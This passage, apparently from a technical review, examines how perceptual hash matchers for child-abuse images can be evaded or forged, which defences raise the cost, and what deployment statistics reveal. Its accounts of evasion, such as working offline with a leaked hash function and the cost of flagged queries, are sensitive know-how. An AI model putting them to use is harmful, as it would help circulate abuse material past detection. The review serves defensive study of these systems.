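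The team also had feedback from an earlier round to work with. In that round, it tested weaker alterations on five faces. With the same variant of the attack, TinEye still found three of the five pictures and Google found all five. The team then strengthened the alterations and tried again. A failed first round on a search engine takes an afternoon of checking results, but on a service that scans for abuse images, those failures would have been eight matches.

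The team applied the same process to a single picture to show the possible harm. After the American election of November 2020, people shared a cropped image of a Pennsylvania election worker with a false claim of fraud. Google returned 160 matches for the image and TinEye returned four, including a newspaper report that explained what the worker was really doing. For an altered version, Google returned 11 matches and TinEye returned none. Neither returned any for a second version, which was altered more aggressively using a different hash function.

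Search engines are an imperfect substitute for a hash matcher. They rank results from billions of pictures and probably combine several techniques, and their operators don't publish how they work. The experiment still shows that an attack prepared on one public function can work against commercial systems of unknown design. The experiment was small because people had to inspect the results by hand, including 2,578 in the main round.

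### When every trial is an upload

To test an evasion on a live service, an attacker has to upload an altered version of a listed abuse image, because a harmless picture would get through anyway. Each failed attempt produces a match, so refining the evasion by trial and error carries a risk of detection that laboratory experiments don't.

Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, proposed counting such failures separately. They write the cost of an attack as

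cost = Q_total × c₀ + Q_flagged × c_flagged

where Q_total is the number of queries, Q_flagged is the number that the detector flags as bad, c₀ is the small cost of any query and c_flagged is the extra cost of a flagged one. Attacks that use only yes-or-no answers originally needed more than 100,000 queries against image classifiers, and later researchers reduced that by a factor of between 10 and 1,000. But in the attacks the team examined, at least half of the queries were flagged.

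The team tried to reduce the share of images that were flagged and tested the result on a commercial detector of adult images. The detector was a learned classifier rather than a hash matcher, but the attacker's problem is similar.

| | Existing attack | Attack designed to avoid flags |
|---|---|---|
| Total queries per picture | 225 | 311 |
| Flagged queries | 172 | 79 |
| Accounts needed if seven flags block an account | 25 | 12 |

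The alterations were noticeable but left the content recognisable. The figure of seven flags comes from Meta's published rules for ordinary violations. Based on such rules, Debenedetti and colleagues estimated that one flagged query is as bad for the attacker as 1,000 to 10,000 ordinary ones. At the lower ratio, the formula gives a total of about 172,000 units for the existing attack and about 79,000 for the new one.

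Avoiding flags can take a very large number of posts. *Rewriting the Budget* (Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2025) works through an example for the social network X. It assumes that ten violations close an account and that half of the queries are flagged, so an ordinary attack would lose its account after about 20 posts. Some attacks designed to avoid flags would need only 100 flagged posts but around a million unflagged ones. At 2,400 posts a day per account, that would use up about 400 accounts. The paper's method balances flagged against unflagged posts and reduces their combined burden by up to 40% in some settings. These figures are calculated from published rules, not from observed account closures.

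Someone flagged for child abuse images risks far more than losing an account, because opening another one doesn't undo a report to NCMEC. Google disables the accounts of people it finds with such material and considers at most two appeals. According to Google's *Transparency Report*, its reports to NCMEC may include information that identifies the user, and NCMEC passes reports on to police forces around the world.

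Suppose each flagged upload has a probability p of leading police to the uploader, independently of the others. The chance of getting through k flagged uploads is then

(1 − p)ᵏ

If p is only 1%, someone who needs 79 flagged uploads has a 45% chance of escaping, and someone who needs 172 has an 18% chance. If p is 5%, the chance for 79 uploads falls below 2%. The true value of p is unknown and surely varies with how well the uploader hides, but even a small risk per upload becomes a large risk of being caught over many attempts.

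An operator that logs uploads may also notice the attack by looking for long runs of nearly identical pictures. In tests on image classifiers, the detector in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) recognised attacks after an average of 20 queries on one collection of pictures and 45 on another. Both are well below 311, the lower query count for the attacks on the adult-image detector. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) argues, without an experiment, that a few hundred flagged queries are more than enough to alert a defender.

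Such logging can miss attacks. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) describes an attack that got past Blacklight, an older detector of this type. Blacklight also couldn't distinguish attacks from innocent runs of similar pictures, which would be a problem on a service where people upload bursts of holiday photographs.

Logging and reporting deter only people who have to experiment on the service. Someone with a local copy of the hash function can experiment at home and upload only the finished picture. Local copies of PhotoDNA, PDQ, pHash and NeuralHash all exist, and an evader can allow for a secret threshold by moving the hash further than necessary. The first upload could still fail, but that is a much smaller risk than 79 failures.

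### Why nobody has measured the deterrent

No published experiment has measured how far an attacker gets against a live hash matcher whose operator logs uploads, closes accounts and reports matches. Debenedetti and colleagues attacked a commercial detector whose operator expected to receive adult images and charged the same for every query, whatever the result. They note that earlier attacks of this kind on real systems also targeted services that offered open access and didn't appear to monitor queries for bad content. The results therefore come from services that had no reason to punish users for their queries.

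Realistic tests are hard to run. Researchers can't lawfully obtain listed abuse images, and the only other way to trigger a match is to forge an image that matches a listed hash, which requires having the hash. Triggering a match could get the researcher's account closed and send a false report to an organisation that has real ones to investigate. Platforms also disclose little about their filters, so an outsider whose picture gets through often can't tell whether the matcher missed it or never checked it.

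An operator could remove most of these obstacles by adding harmless pictures to a separate test list and letting researchers attack it through ordinary accounts. The operator would log their uploads as usual but not report them to the police. This would measure how many uploads an attacker can make before the operator notices, but not how many people the prospect of arrest deters.

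## Defences and how much they raise the cost

An attacker who searches for a successful alteration by trial and error relies on the matcher giving consistent results. If an alteration changes three bits of the hash in one trial, it will do the same in the next, so the attacker can build on it. Some defences therefore make the matcher's results less predictable. Others replace the hash with one that is harder to change, or add checks after the hash comparison.

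### Random errors in the hash

*Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* proposes the simplest defence, in which the operator flips a random share of the bits in each hash. An attacker who sees only hashes learns which way to alter a picture by making a small change of size β and dividing the resulting change in hash distance by β. This division magnifies random errors of size σ in the distance to σ/β. Madden and colleagues estimate that the noise can then have well over 10,000 times the power of the signal. Averaging repeated trials reduces noise power in proportion to their number, so one usable reading could take more than 10,000 trials, whereas the study allowed 5,000 for a whole attack.

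With 10% of the bits flipped, the best attack changed at least 30% of the PhotoDNA hash for 27% of pictures, down from 92%. For NeuralHash, the share fell from 28% to 2%. But an evader rarely needs to change that much, and the attack still changed at least 20% of the PhotoDNA hash for 99 of 100 pictures. Flipping 20% or 30% of the bits gave almost the same results as flipping 10%, which is odd if the noise stops the attack.

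The noise also affects genuine matches. Flipping 10% of a PDQ hash moves it by about 26 bits, nearly the whole recommended threshold of 30. A copy that ordinary handling had moved by 30 bits would end up about 50 bits away on average. The operator would have to raise the threshold to about 50 to catch it, and matches near that threshold would depend on chance. The noise doesn't hinder someone who has a local copy of the hash function and can run it without the noise.

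### Noisy comparisons and hardened pictures

*Double Down on Defense* introduced DualShield, a defence with two parts, in August 2026. In the first part, the operator adds random noise to both the upload and the listed picture, hashes them, repeats this many times and goes with the majority result. An alteration that pushes an upload just past the threshold may then fail, because many of the noisy versions fall back inside it. In the second part, called hardening, the publisher alters a picture slightly before it goes online so that later copies will match it more firmly.

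The experiments covered eight learned hashes, including NeuralHash, with 300 pairs of pictures at each of three attack sizes. The white-box attacker knew the hash, the threshold and the defence. The black-box attacker saw only hash distances and could make up to 1,500 queries. The table gives average success rates for evasion. The columns for six hashes are recalculated from the detailed results.

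| Defence | White-box, all eight hashes | White-box, six hashes | Black-box, all eight hashes | Black-box, six hashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.6% | 100% | 20.6% | 27.5% |
| Noisy comparisons only | 43.8% | 58.4% | 18.0% | 24.0% |
| Noisy comparisons and hardening | 11.8% | 15.8% | 1.3% | 1.7% |

The six-hash columns leave out two hashes that barely distinguished between pictures. At the threshold used, one matched every pair of unrelated pictures and the other matched about 6% of them. A hash that matches nearly everything is hard to evade, so both lowered the averages.

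Even so, the full defence made evasion much harder. The smallest attack always defeated NeuralHash without the defence, but never with it. The largest still defeated the defended version 60% of the time, but the altered pictures had a structural similarity to the originals of only about 0.2. The white-box figures may overstate the defence's strength, because the paper doesn't describe the attacker averaging over the defender's noise, a standard way to attack a randomised defence.

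Most of the benefit comes from hardening, which doesn't help against CSAM because curators first see an abuse image after someone has circulated it, and they can't harden the copies already out there. That leaves only the noisy comparisons. On the six usable hashes, these still let the white-box attacker succeed more than half the time and hardly affected the black-box attacker.

Noisy comparisons are also hard to use for services that hold only hashes, because the operator needs the listed picture itself to add noise to it. Adding noise only to the upload would avoid this problem, and the same kind of proof would apply, but the experiments didn't test that version.

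The full defence also raised the share of mildly edited copies that NeuralHash missed from zero to 7.7%. For SSCD, a learned copy detector, the share rose from 0.5% to 23.6%. Pictures hardened for NeuralHash had an average structural similarity of about 0.74 to their originals, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's word "imperceptible". The test for false matches found none, but it used only 2,000 unrelated pairs per hash. The true rate could still be one in 700, which would be far too high for a list of millions.

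### What the certificate covers

DualShield also has a certificate, a mathematical guarantee that no change below a certain size can turn a match into a non-match. Suppose a noisy comparison produces a match with probability p, and the noise in each colour value follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. An attacker changes the upload by δ, whose size, ‖δ‖, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values.

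In the worst case, the noise outcomes that produce a match all lie on one side of a flat boundary, and the attacker pushes the picture straight towards it. Only noise in that direction then matters, which reduces the problem to a single bell curve. Let Φ(z) be the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. The boundary is σΦ⁻¹(p) away from the unaltered picture. A push of ‖δ‖ uses up part of that distance, so the probability of a match is still at least

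Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ)

Matches remain in the majority while this exceeds one half, which it does whenever ‖δ‖ is smaller than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

The experiments used a σ of 0.1 and estimated p from 5,000 noisy comparisons for each pair. Even if all 5,000 match, the 99.9% confidence lower bound on p is only 0.9986, which caps R at 0.2993. Seven of the eight hashes averaged exactly 0.2993, and NeuralHash averaged 0.2987. The certified radius of about 0.3 therefore mostly reflects the number of comparisons rather than the strength of any particular hash. Raising it to 0.4 with the same noise would take about 218,000 comparisons per pair.

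The attacks in the same experiments had sizes of 40, 90 and 180. The two sets of figures are directly comparable because they use the same measure, taken over the 786,432 colour values of a 512-by-512 picture, with each value on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Change to the picture | Size | Typical change per colour value, in steps out of 255 |
|---|---|---|
| Certified radius | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| Rounding every colour value to a whole step | 1.0 | 0.29 |
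| Smallest attack | 40 | 12 |
| Middle attack | 90 | 26 |
| Largest attack | 180 | 52 |

The smallest attack is more than 130 times the certified radius, and the largest is about 600 times. Even the rounding from saving a resized picture as an ordinary file typically exceeds it. The proof is sound and holds against attacks not yet invented, but it covers only changes far smaller than those an evader would make. The evidence for DualShield at realistic attack sizes comes entirely from the experiments.

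### Training a hash with proofs

In *CertPHash*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks to reproduce PhotoDNA or PDQ hashes, with a guaranteed limit on how much any small change to a picture could alter its hash.

The proof follows ranges of values through the network. Suppose an input can lie anywhere between −1 and 2. A layer that doubles it gives a range of −2 to 4, and a step that replaces negative numbers with zero gives 0 to 4. Two more layers, which multiply by 3 and by 4, widen this to 0 to 48. If every hash in the final range lies within the match threshold, no permitted change can evade the matcher. Training favours networks that keep these ranges narrow and the hashes of different pictures apart.

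For the PhotoDNA version, the proof covered all 10,000 test photographs against any change of up to eight steps out of 255 in each colour value. Yang and colleagues could certify only 0.01% of the photographs for a similar network trained against simulated attacks but without proofs. But the photographs were only 64 pixels square, and the threshold was 1,800, a loose estimate that Prokos and colleagues derived from 157 photographs. A loose threshold makes it easier to prove that no altered photograph can escape a match, so a realistic one would weaken the guarantee.

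The proof against crafted collisions is much more limited. It requires working out every input that could produce a similar hash, which was feasible only for a small network and pictures of handwritten digits, where it covered 95% of the pictures. On photographs, the evidence comes from attacks, whose success rate fell from 90% to 19%. The rate fell almost as far, to 22%, for the network trained without proofs.

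Researchers disagree about how much this training reduces accuracy. Yang and colleagues found no loss. They measured how reliably a hash ranks an altered copy as closer to its original than an unrelated picture, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guesswork. Their hash scored 0.98, against 0.93 for PhotoDNA and 0.92 for PDQ. But a score of 0.98 means that an unrelated picture ranks closer than a true copy about one time in 50. The version that scored 0.98 was also trained to resist changes of one step, not eight.

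Later tests of the PDQ version were much less favourable, and in the DualShield experiments it matched every unrelated pair. Measurements in *RD-PHash*, by Jiang, Sun and colleagues, suggest that this happened because its bits carry too little information. Their average entropy was 0.43 to 0.50 per bit, compared with 1.00 for PDQ itself and 1 for a fair coin. A bit has an entropy of 0.43 if it takes the same value in about 91% of pictures. If every bit were like that, unrelated pictures would differ in only about 16% of their bits, and the DualShield experiments counted any difference up to 20% as a match. At PDQ's recommended threshold of 30 bits, a few per cent of unrelated pairs would still match. These results don't directly contradict those of Yang and colleagues, who tested their PDQ version only on handwritten digits.

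Training a hash against attacks without proving that it resists them can also fail badly. *DINOHash* presents a hash trained this way to trace AI-generated images and describes it as resistant to adversaries. In the DualShield experiments, the white-box attack defeated the undefended version of this hash every time, at all three sizes.

### Strengthening the weak bits

Jiang and colleagues propose a change to pHash and PDQ that needs no training. In any picture a few waves are strong, but most are close to the cut-off that decides their bits, so an evader can flip those bits with small changes. The modified hash first mixes the waves using a fixed matrix that spreads their strength evenly, then compares the results with the cut-off.

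Suppose two waves have strengths of 8 and 0.2, and the cut-off is zero. A change of just over 0.2 flips the second bit. Replacing the two numbers with their sum and difference, each divided by √2, gives about 5.8 and 5.5. Flipping either bit now takes a change of at least 5.5.

On 400 pictures, this reduced the number of bits that attacks flipped by up to 71%, even when the attacker knew the matrix. The modified PDQ's bits remained as informative as before. The matrix preserves lengths, so it doesn't alter the minimum change that Jain and colleagues calculated for pHash without its rounding step. It helps by removing easily flipped bits. The team tested only evasion, and the method doesn't apply to PhotoDNA or NeuralHash.

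### A cryptographic guarantee

Cryptographers have a stricter notion called property-preserving hashing. The designer chooses a precise yes-or-no question about two inputs, such as whether their total difference is at most t, and a procedure must compute the answer from the two hashes alone. In the robust version, the chance of a wrong answer must be negligible even if an attacker knows the hash function and chooses both inputs. An evader therefore has to change the picture by more than t to avoid a match.

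Such a hash can't be very short, as Asghar, Zhang and Kaafar (2025) explain in *Property-Preserving Hashing for ℓ1-Distance Predicates*, using an earlier argument about strings of n bits. Suppose the hash reveals whether any string differs from the original in at most t positions. Someone who guesses a string that differs in exactly t positions can flip its bits one at a time, see which flips change the answer from yes to no, and recover the original. There are C(n, t) such strings, so this is about C(n, t) times as likely to succeed as guessing the original directly. A hash of m bits can improve the chance of guessing the original by a factor of at most 2ᵐ, so m must be at least about log₂ C(n, t).

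Asghar and colleagues built the first such hash for the total difference between the colour values of two pictures, counting increases and decreases separately. The hash is roughly t × log₂ n bits long, where n is the number of colour values in a picture. For a 224-by-224 colour picture and a t of 15,052, that is 258,889 bits, about a fifth the size of the uncompressed picture and a thousand times the length of a PDQ hash.

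Spread over 150,528 colour values, that t allows an average change of only a tenth of one step out of 255. By the same formula, tolerating an average change of 1% of the brightness range would require a hash more than five times as large as the picture. Comparison is also slow. With the picture split into 1,000 blocks, it took about 0.013 seconds per block at a 1% change, or 13 seconds per pair. Checking one upload against five million entries would take about two years on a single processor, though many processors could share the work.

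The guarantee covers only evasion, because the team couldn't rule out an attacker constructing a collision. It also measures differences in colour values rather than in how pictures look, and ordinary handling can change most of those values without visibly changing the picture.

### Secrecy and extra checks

Operators can also keep the hash unchanged and restrict the system around it. These measures hinder different attacks, and several that hinder one attack make the other easier.

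| Measure | Evasion | Crafted collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Secret hash function | Harder until it leaks | Harder until it leaks |
| Secret list | No effect | Harder |
| Second hash, with both required to match | Easier | Harder |
| Second hash, with either match sufficient | Harder | Easier |
| Several matches required before anyone acts | Easier | Harder |
| Human review of matches | No effect | Harder |

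Secrecy protected PhotoDNA for about eleven years and NeuralHash for 13 days after Apple's announcement. A single leak ends this protection permanently unless the operator changes the function.

A hidden second hash, like the one Apple planned, makes only forgery harder. When both hashes must match, evaders can even choose which one to defeat.

An operator could instead act on a match from either hash, so that an evader has to defeat both. The gain may be modest, because the most transferable alterations that Hao and colleagues tested evaded an unfamiliar hash function about 77% of the time. At that rate, a hidden second hash would catch roughly one in four altered pictures. It would also add false matches of its own, and someone forging a match would need to fool only one of the two hashes.

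Requiring a minimum number of matches lets someone store more listed pictures before being reported. If the minimum is 30 and their alterations work the same 77% of the time, they could store about 130 before expecting to reach it. Without a minimum, they would probably trigger a report within the first few uploads.

Human reviewers can dismiss a harmless picture whatever its hash, so they are the strongest check against forgery, as long as forgeries don't arrive faster than they can review them. In the Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) take a similar view of fingerprints used instead to establish where a picture or recording came from. They consider fingerprinting unsuitable for high-confidence validation but valuable to investigators who examine cases by hand.

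### Longer hashes reveal more

A longer hash can reduce chance matches but doesn't rule them out. Even with PhotoDNA, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found the first near-collisions after about 25,000 to 131,000 evaluations, depending on the threshold.

A longer hash also reveals more about the picture. In *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools*, Hawkes, Weinert and colleagues (2024) trained a network to reconstruct a portrait from its hash. They used 1,000 celebrity portraits and a graphics card from 2015, and training took about 86 hours. The reconstructions showed hair colour, hair length, face shape and some of the background. PhotoDNA, the longest of the four hashes they tried, arguably gave the best likenesses.

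Madden and colleagues measured the same pattern with a different network. The table shows the structural similarity between the recovered pictures and the originals.

| Hash | Length in bits | Celebrity portraits | Varied photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoDNA | 1,152 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| PDQ | 256 | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| NeuralHash | 96 | 0.29 | 0.14 |

Hawkes and colleagues argue that hashes need almost as much care as the pictures, but Madden and colleagues consider them safe, because nobody could identify a person from the recovered faces and attempts to reconstruct the varied photographs produced nothing meaningful. An earlier version of their study, *Assessing the Adversarial Security of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms* (2024), had concluded that originals can be reconstructed and that this raises significant privacy concerns.

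A network trained on portraits will produce a plausible face from almost any hash, so a realistic result can make the hash seem to reveal more than it did. But hair, pose and background might be enough to confirm a suspicion about who is in a picture. Abuse images may also resemble one another more than the varied photographs did, which would make them easier to reconstruct.

Randomly flipping bits in a hash adds little privacy unless many bits are flipped. For PhotoDNA on the varied photographs, flipping 10% of the bits left the similarity at 0.41, and flipping 30% reduced it to 0.21. Hawkes and colleagues recommend cryptographic matching instead, so that hashes no longer circulate in readable form. Cryptographic matching protects the people in the pictures, but it doesn't make evasion or forgery harder for someone with a local copy of the hash function.

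### Replacing a broken hash

An operator whose hash function has leaked could switch to a new one, but getting the original pictures to rehash would be difficult. The hashing itself would be quick. At the 0.08 seconds per picture that Dalins and colleagues measured for PDQ, a single processor could hash five million pictures in under five days.

In some cases no central body has ever had the original images. NCMEC's Take It Down service is for people who appear in sexual images taken when they were under 18. It computes a PDQ hash on the person's own device and sends only the hash. In 2023 it received about 89,000 hashes. To move that list to a new hash function, NCMEC would have to ask each person to come back and hash the picture again, and some will no longer have it. Until then, participating platforms would have to run both functions or stop looking for those images.

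A new function would also miss many of the altered copies already in circulation, because alterations that evade one function often evade another. But most existing forgeries would stop matching.

Most of the stronger defences also require the original pictures. CertPHash, the modified PDQ and property-preserving hashes need them to compute a new list, and DualShield's noisy comparisons, as tested, need them too. An organisation that holds only hashes can adopt random bit flips, secrecy, a minimum number of matches and human review without anyone's help. Of these, only random bit flips and secrecy hinder evasion, and neither works against someone who already has a local copy.

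## What deployed systems show

PhotoDNA and similar matchers find millions of abuse images a year, even though someone with a laptop can now defeat PhotoDNA in minutes. Child-protection organisations and the companies that run the matchers publish the counts, which measure several different things.

### Reports, files and hashes

NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts 21.3 million reports of suspected child sexual exploitation, nearly all from online companies. This total is not a count of matches, because it includes 1.4 million reports of people approaching children online, which may involve no listed picture. Facebook, Instagram and Threads sent NCMEC more than 2 million reports in one quarter, including more than 486,000 about inappropriate contact with children, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025*.

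The attached files are a better guide to what hash matching can do. Companies sent NCMEC 29.4 million images and 26.3 million videos in 2025. NCMEC found that 13.9 million of the images and 7.3 million of the videos were unique. The other 34.5 million files, or 62%, were repeats. Pictures of one child have circulated for 20 years and appeared more than 1.4 million times in submissions. NCMEC doesn't break the files down by how companies found them, but repetition on this scale makes a hash list useful.

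The hash lists have grown. At the end of 2025 NCMEC was sharing 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies, more than twice as many hashes as in 2021. Its analysts look at each picture or video at least three times before listing it. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a non-profit that finds abuse images and gets them removed, had 3,224,085 hashes, including 317,101 added that year, according to its *All-time hash data*. Fifty-four of its members subscribed to the list. According to the IWF's *Annual Report 2025*, staff assessed 451,210 reports and confirmed 311,610. These figures count what IWF staff examined, not how often members' software matched a listed hash.

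### How often a match is wrong

A temporary European Union law that let companies scan private messages also required them to publish their false-positive rates. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) collects the results. Meta and Google gave usable figures for matching, but they counted errors differently.

| Company and year | Items counted | Errors | Error rate | What counted as an error |
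|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2023 | 3.6 million | 11,600 | 0.32% | Meta restored the item after an appeal |
| Meta, 2024 | 1.5 million | 1,800 | 0.12% | Meta restored the item after an appeal |
| Google, 2023 | 1,576 | 18 | 1.14% | A reviewer did not confirm the match |
| Google, 2024 | 1,834 | 10 | 0.54% | A reviewer did not confirm the match |

Meta's *Processing under EU Regulation 2021/1232* (2025) reports that in 2024 the company acted on about 1.5 million images and videos that its software had matched in Messenger and Instagram conversations involving a user in the EU. Users appealed about 76,900 of those decisions, and Meta reversed about 1,800. The company's 0.12% figure is the number of reversals as a share of all the images and videos it acted on.

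The 0.12% rate therefore counts the 95% of decisions that nobody appealed as correct. Among the appealed decisions, 2.3% were wrong. If the rest had been wrong equally often, Meta would have made about 35,000 mistakes instead of 1,800. The true number is surely lower than 35,000, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal, but some of them won't bother. Meta says that human reviewers also audit daily samples of matches, which would give a better estimate, but its report doesn't include their results.

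Google's method is sounder because it relies on reviewers rather than users' complaints. But ten errors is a small number, so the true rate for 2024 could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 1%. Neither company explains its errors. Some may have occurred because a curator added a lawful picture to the list, in which case the hash function worked as intended.

These are also shares of matches, not of uploads, so they can't be compared directly with the laboratory collision rates. A rough comparison is possible for Microsoft, which reported scanning 9.6 billion items worldwide in 2024 and identifying about 26,000 as CSAM. The celebrity portraits implied that PhotoDNA, at a threshold of 150, would falsely match one upload in 4,000. At that rate, Microsoft would have had 2.4 million false matches, and its reviewers would have had to discard about 90 for every real one. It is much more likely that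 ordinary uploads collide far less often than portraits do, or that Microsoft uses a stricter threshold.

The Commission also repeated its claim that some tools have a false-positive rate as low as 1 in 50 billion. Microsoft's records can't confirm that rate. The company scanned about 21 billion items over the two years, reported reversing decisions on 34, and considered its data insufficient to calculate an error rate.

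### Misses leave no record

All these rates describe pictures that a matcher flagged. If someone alters a listed picture and the matcher misses it, that picture is never counted as a match, an appeal or an error. A matcher can have a low false-positive rate and still miss many pictures. EDRi (2024), a network of European digital-rights groups, cites press reporting that software from the child-safety organisation Thorn had an advertised false-positive rate of 0.1% but missed one item in five at that setting.

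Facebook's "proactive rate" has the same limitation. *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2019 Edition* (Rosen, 2019) defines it as the share of removed content that the company found before anyone reported it. The rate for child nudity and sexual exploitation had been above 99% for a year.

Suppose people upload 1,000 copies of a listed picture. The matcher catches 600, users report six of the others, and 394 go unnoticed. Facebook would have removed 606 copies, 600 of them before any user reported them. Its proactive rate would be 99%, although the matcher missed 40% of the uploads. Now suppose evasion improves, and the matcher catches only 300 copies and users report three. The proactive rate is still 99%, but total removals have halved, which an outsider might mistake for an improvement.

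Removals also depend on how thoroughly a company searches. Facebook removed 5.8 million items in this category in the first quarter of 2019 and 11.6 million in the third, after improving how it added items to its internal database. Changes in the law affect reporting too. When EU privacy rules first barred companies from scanning private messages, in December 2020, reports about EU countries fell by about 58%, according to NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights* (2026). Reports stayed down until a temporary exemption took effect, and nothing suggests that the abuse itself had fallen by nearly as much.

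That exemption expired on 3 April 2026. Agence Europe's *Despite expiry of ePrivacy derogation* reports that Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snapchat said they would keep scanning. The European Parliament's *Temporary derogation from the ePrivacy directive* (2026), a resolution adopted on 9 July, dealt with a new exemption. Comparisons between years are therefore unreliable. NCMEC's *Data Insights* also warns that its figures show only the level of reporting, not how common the crimes are.

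To measure misses, someone has to examine content that the matcher let through. Facebook tried this by sampling what users viewed. For its most serious categories it found too few violations to estimate a rate, so Rosen gives only a ceiling of 4 views per 10,000. Sampling avoids the selection effect, but the ceiling isn't very informative, since it would allow 400,000 such views per billion. Ofcom's *Draft Guidance on appropriate proportion of human review* (2026) advises operators that checking a matcher properly is likely to require people to review undetected content, including content that users have reported. User reports are least useful in private conversations, where the sender and the recipient may both want the picture.

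### The Christchurch video

Misses are easier to see when the material is public and many people are looking for it. On 15 March 2019 a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, killing 51 people, and broadcast the attack live on Facebook. Facebook's account of what followed describes the best-documented case of mass re-uploading against a matcher.

The broadcast had fewer than 200 views while it was live, according to *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* (Rosen, 2019). The first user report arrived 29 minutes after the broadcast began and 12 minutes after it ended. The video had about 4,000 views by the time Facebook removed it, within minutes of hearing from the police. No matcher could have stopped the original, because it wasn't on any list, and Facebook's classifiers didn't recognise it either. A user of the message board 8chan posted a link to a copy before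 Facebook knew about the video.

Over the first 24 hours, Facebook blocked more than 1.2 million copies at upload and removed about 300,000 more after people had posted them. The matcher stopped about 80% of the copies Facebook found, but it must have stopped a smaller, unknown share of all the copies uploaded.

*Update on New Zealand* (Sonderby, 2019) reports that Facebook had hashed the original video but found re-recorded copies harder to detect. Facebook eventually blocked more than 800 visually distinct variants. Rosen attributes these variants to two groups. A core community worked together to upload versions edited to defeat detection. A much broader group, including websites seeking an audience, re-recorded or re-cut the video for their own purposes and made it harder to match without meaning to.

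Facebook changed its detector during the attack. It added each version of the video it found to an internal database so that later copies would match, according to a spokesperson quoted in Stanford Law School's *Why The New Zealand Shooting Video Keeps Circulating*. It also brought in an experimental system that compared soundtracks, which could recognise some copies whose pictures had changed too much to match.

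If the first day's figures were spread evenly over 800 variants, about 375 copies of each would have got through and about 1,500 would have been blocked. The real distribution was surely very uneven, and Facebook may have found some of the variants after the first day. But the averages suggest why extending a list works against a crowd. Once Facebook finds a new variant and adds it to the list, everyone who later shares that variant is blocked. But somebody has to find each variant first, and copies get through until then.

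By 30 September, Facebook had removed more than 4.5 million items related to the attack. According to the NZ Herald, Facebook had found over 97% of them before anyone reported them, mostly by matching them at upload. The 97% isn't comparable with the 80% from the first day, because it includes items that Facebook found after people had posted them. The 4.5 million items also included non-graphic reports from news organisations as well as copies of the video, according to RNZ's *4.5m Christchurch mosque attacks related pieces of content removed from Facebook* (2019).

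In March 2020, the Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* identified eight versions of the video still on Facebook, all apparently there since shortly after the attack. Either Facebook had not checked those old posts against its enlarged list, or the versions still didn't match anything on it. Eight is very few compared with 1.5 million, but these are only the copies one watchdog happened to find.

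### Why so many people are still caught

Laboratory studies measure how well evasion works for someone who attempts it. The number of people a matcher catches also depends on how many attempt it. If ordinary misses are ignored, the share of listed uploads that a matcher catches is

1 − a × e

where a is the share of uploads that someone has altered to evade it, and e is the share of those that get through. With a local copy of the hash function, e can be close to 1. If a is only 5%, the matcher still catches 95% of uploads.

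Nobody knows the value of a for abuse images, because the uploads needed to calculate it leave no record. The 34.5 million repeated files that NCMEC received in 2025 show that a lot of known material circulates in a form that companies can detect. The most likely explanation is that most people who share it make no effort to hide it, although the figure doesn't prove this. Evasion takes knowledge and preparation, and a single failure can lead to a police report.

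Rosen says that some people shared the Christchurch video to promote the killer's actions, while others were curious or wanted to condemn the attack. Many of them had no reason to think about a matcher. People who share abuse images have more to fear and might adapt more often, so the 80% figure from Christchurch may not apply to them.

A hash list also lets many companies reuse the work of confirming a picture. Once NCMEC's analysts have confirmed one, any of the 78 companies using the list can look for it in every upload for years. The same approach helps victims of intimate-image abuse. In STV News' *Ofcom's push to tackle intimate image abuse falls short, survivors say*, an Ofcom official explains that someone who reports a picture once can have it blocked on many services.

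However, not every service uses hash matching. More than 2,000 companies have registered to report to NCMEC, but just over 300 sent reports in 2025, and five companies accounted for more than three-quarters of the total. Someone who wants to avoid detection may find it easier to use a service without a matcher than to alter a picture.

### Evidence of evasion and forgery

The core group of Christchurch re-uploaders deliberately worked against a matcher. Facebook didn't say how many people were in the group or how many of the 300,000 missed copies were theirs. It described edited videos but gave no indication that anyone ran a hash function themselves to find the smallest effective change, as researchers do.

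There is much less public evidence about abuse images. The reports from NCMEC, the IWF, Meta and the European Commission document no case of an offender altering a listed image to get it past a perceptual hash. They do document other obstacles to matching, including encryption. Meta's 2024 figures cover only conversations without end-to-end encryption, and Martin (2026) reports in *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* that campaigners in Britain argue abusers use encrypted services to escape detection. Police are better placed than companies to look for altered copies, because they can search a seized collection for pictures that resemble listed ones but don't match.

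Those reports also contain no case of someone using a crafted collision to incriminate another person. This is weak evidence that nobody has tried, because if a reviewer dismissed a forged picture, the company would probably count it as a false positive. Neither Meta nor Google explains its false positives, so the ten matches that Google's reviewers rejected in 2024 could have had any cause.

Someone could also frame another person by sending them real abuse images. That would be a serious crime, but it would require no technical skill, and a reviewer would confirm the match instead of dismissing it. Martin reports that Ofcom's new rules on banning users allow exceptions for victims, and potentially for people who promptly report unwanted images, because abusers may send such material to harass the recipient.

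### Images that are on no list

Generative AI weakens hash matching without any attack on the hash, because a newly generated abuse image is not on any list of known images. Biometric Update's *UK regulator backs automated systems to detect explicit deepfakes* describes some generated variants as designed to evade detection databases, but a new image evades them even if its maker did not intend it to.

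The effect depends on how often people share each image. Suppose there are N uploads of U different pictures, none of them listed at the start, and curators list each picture the moment its first copy appears. The matcher can then catch at most N − U uploads, which as a share of the total is

1 − U/N

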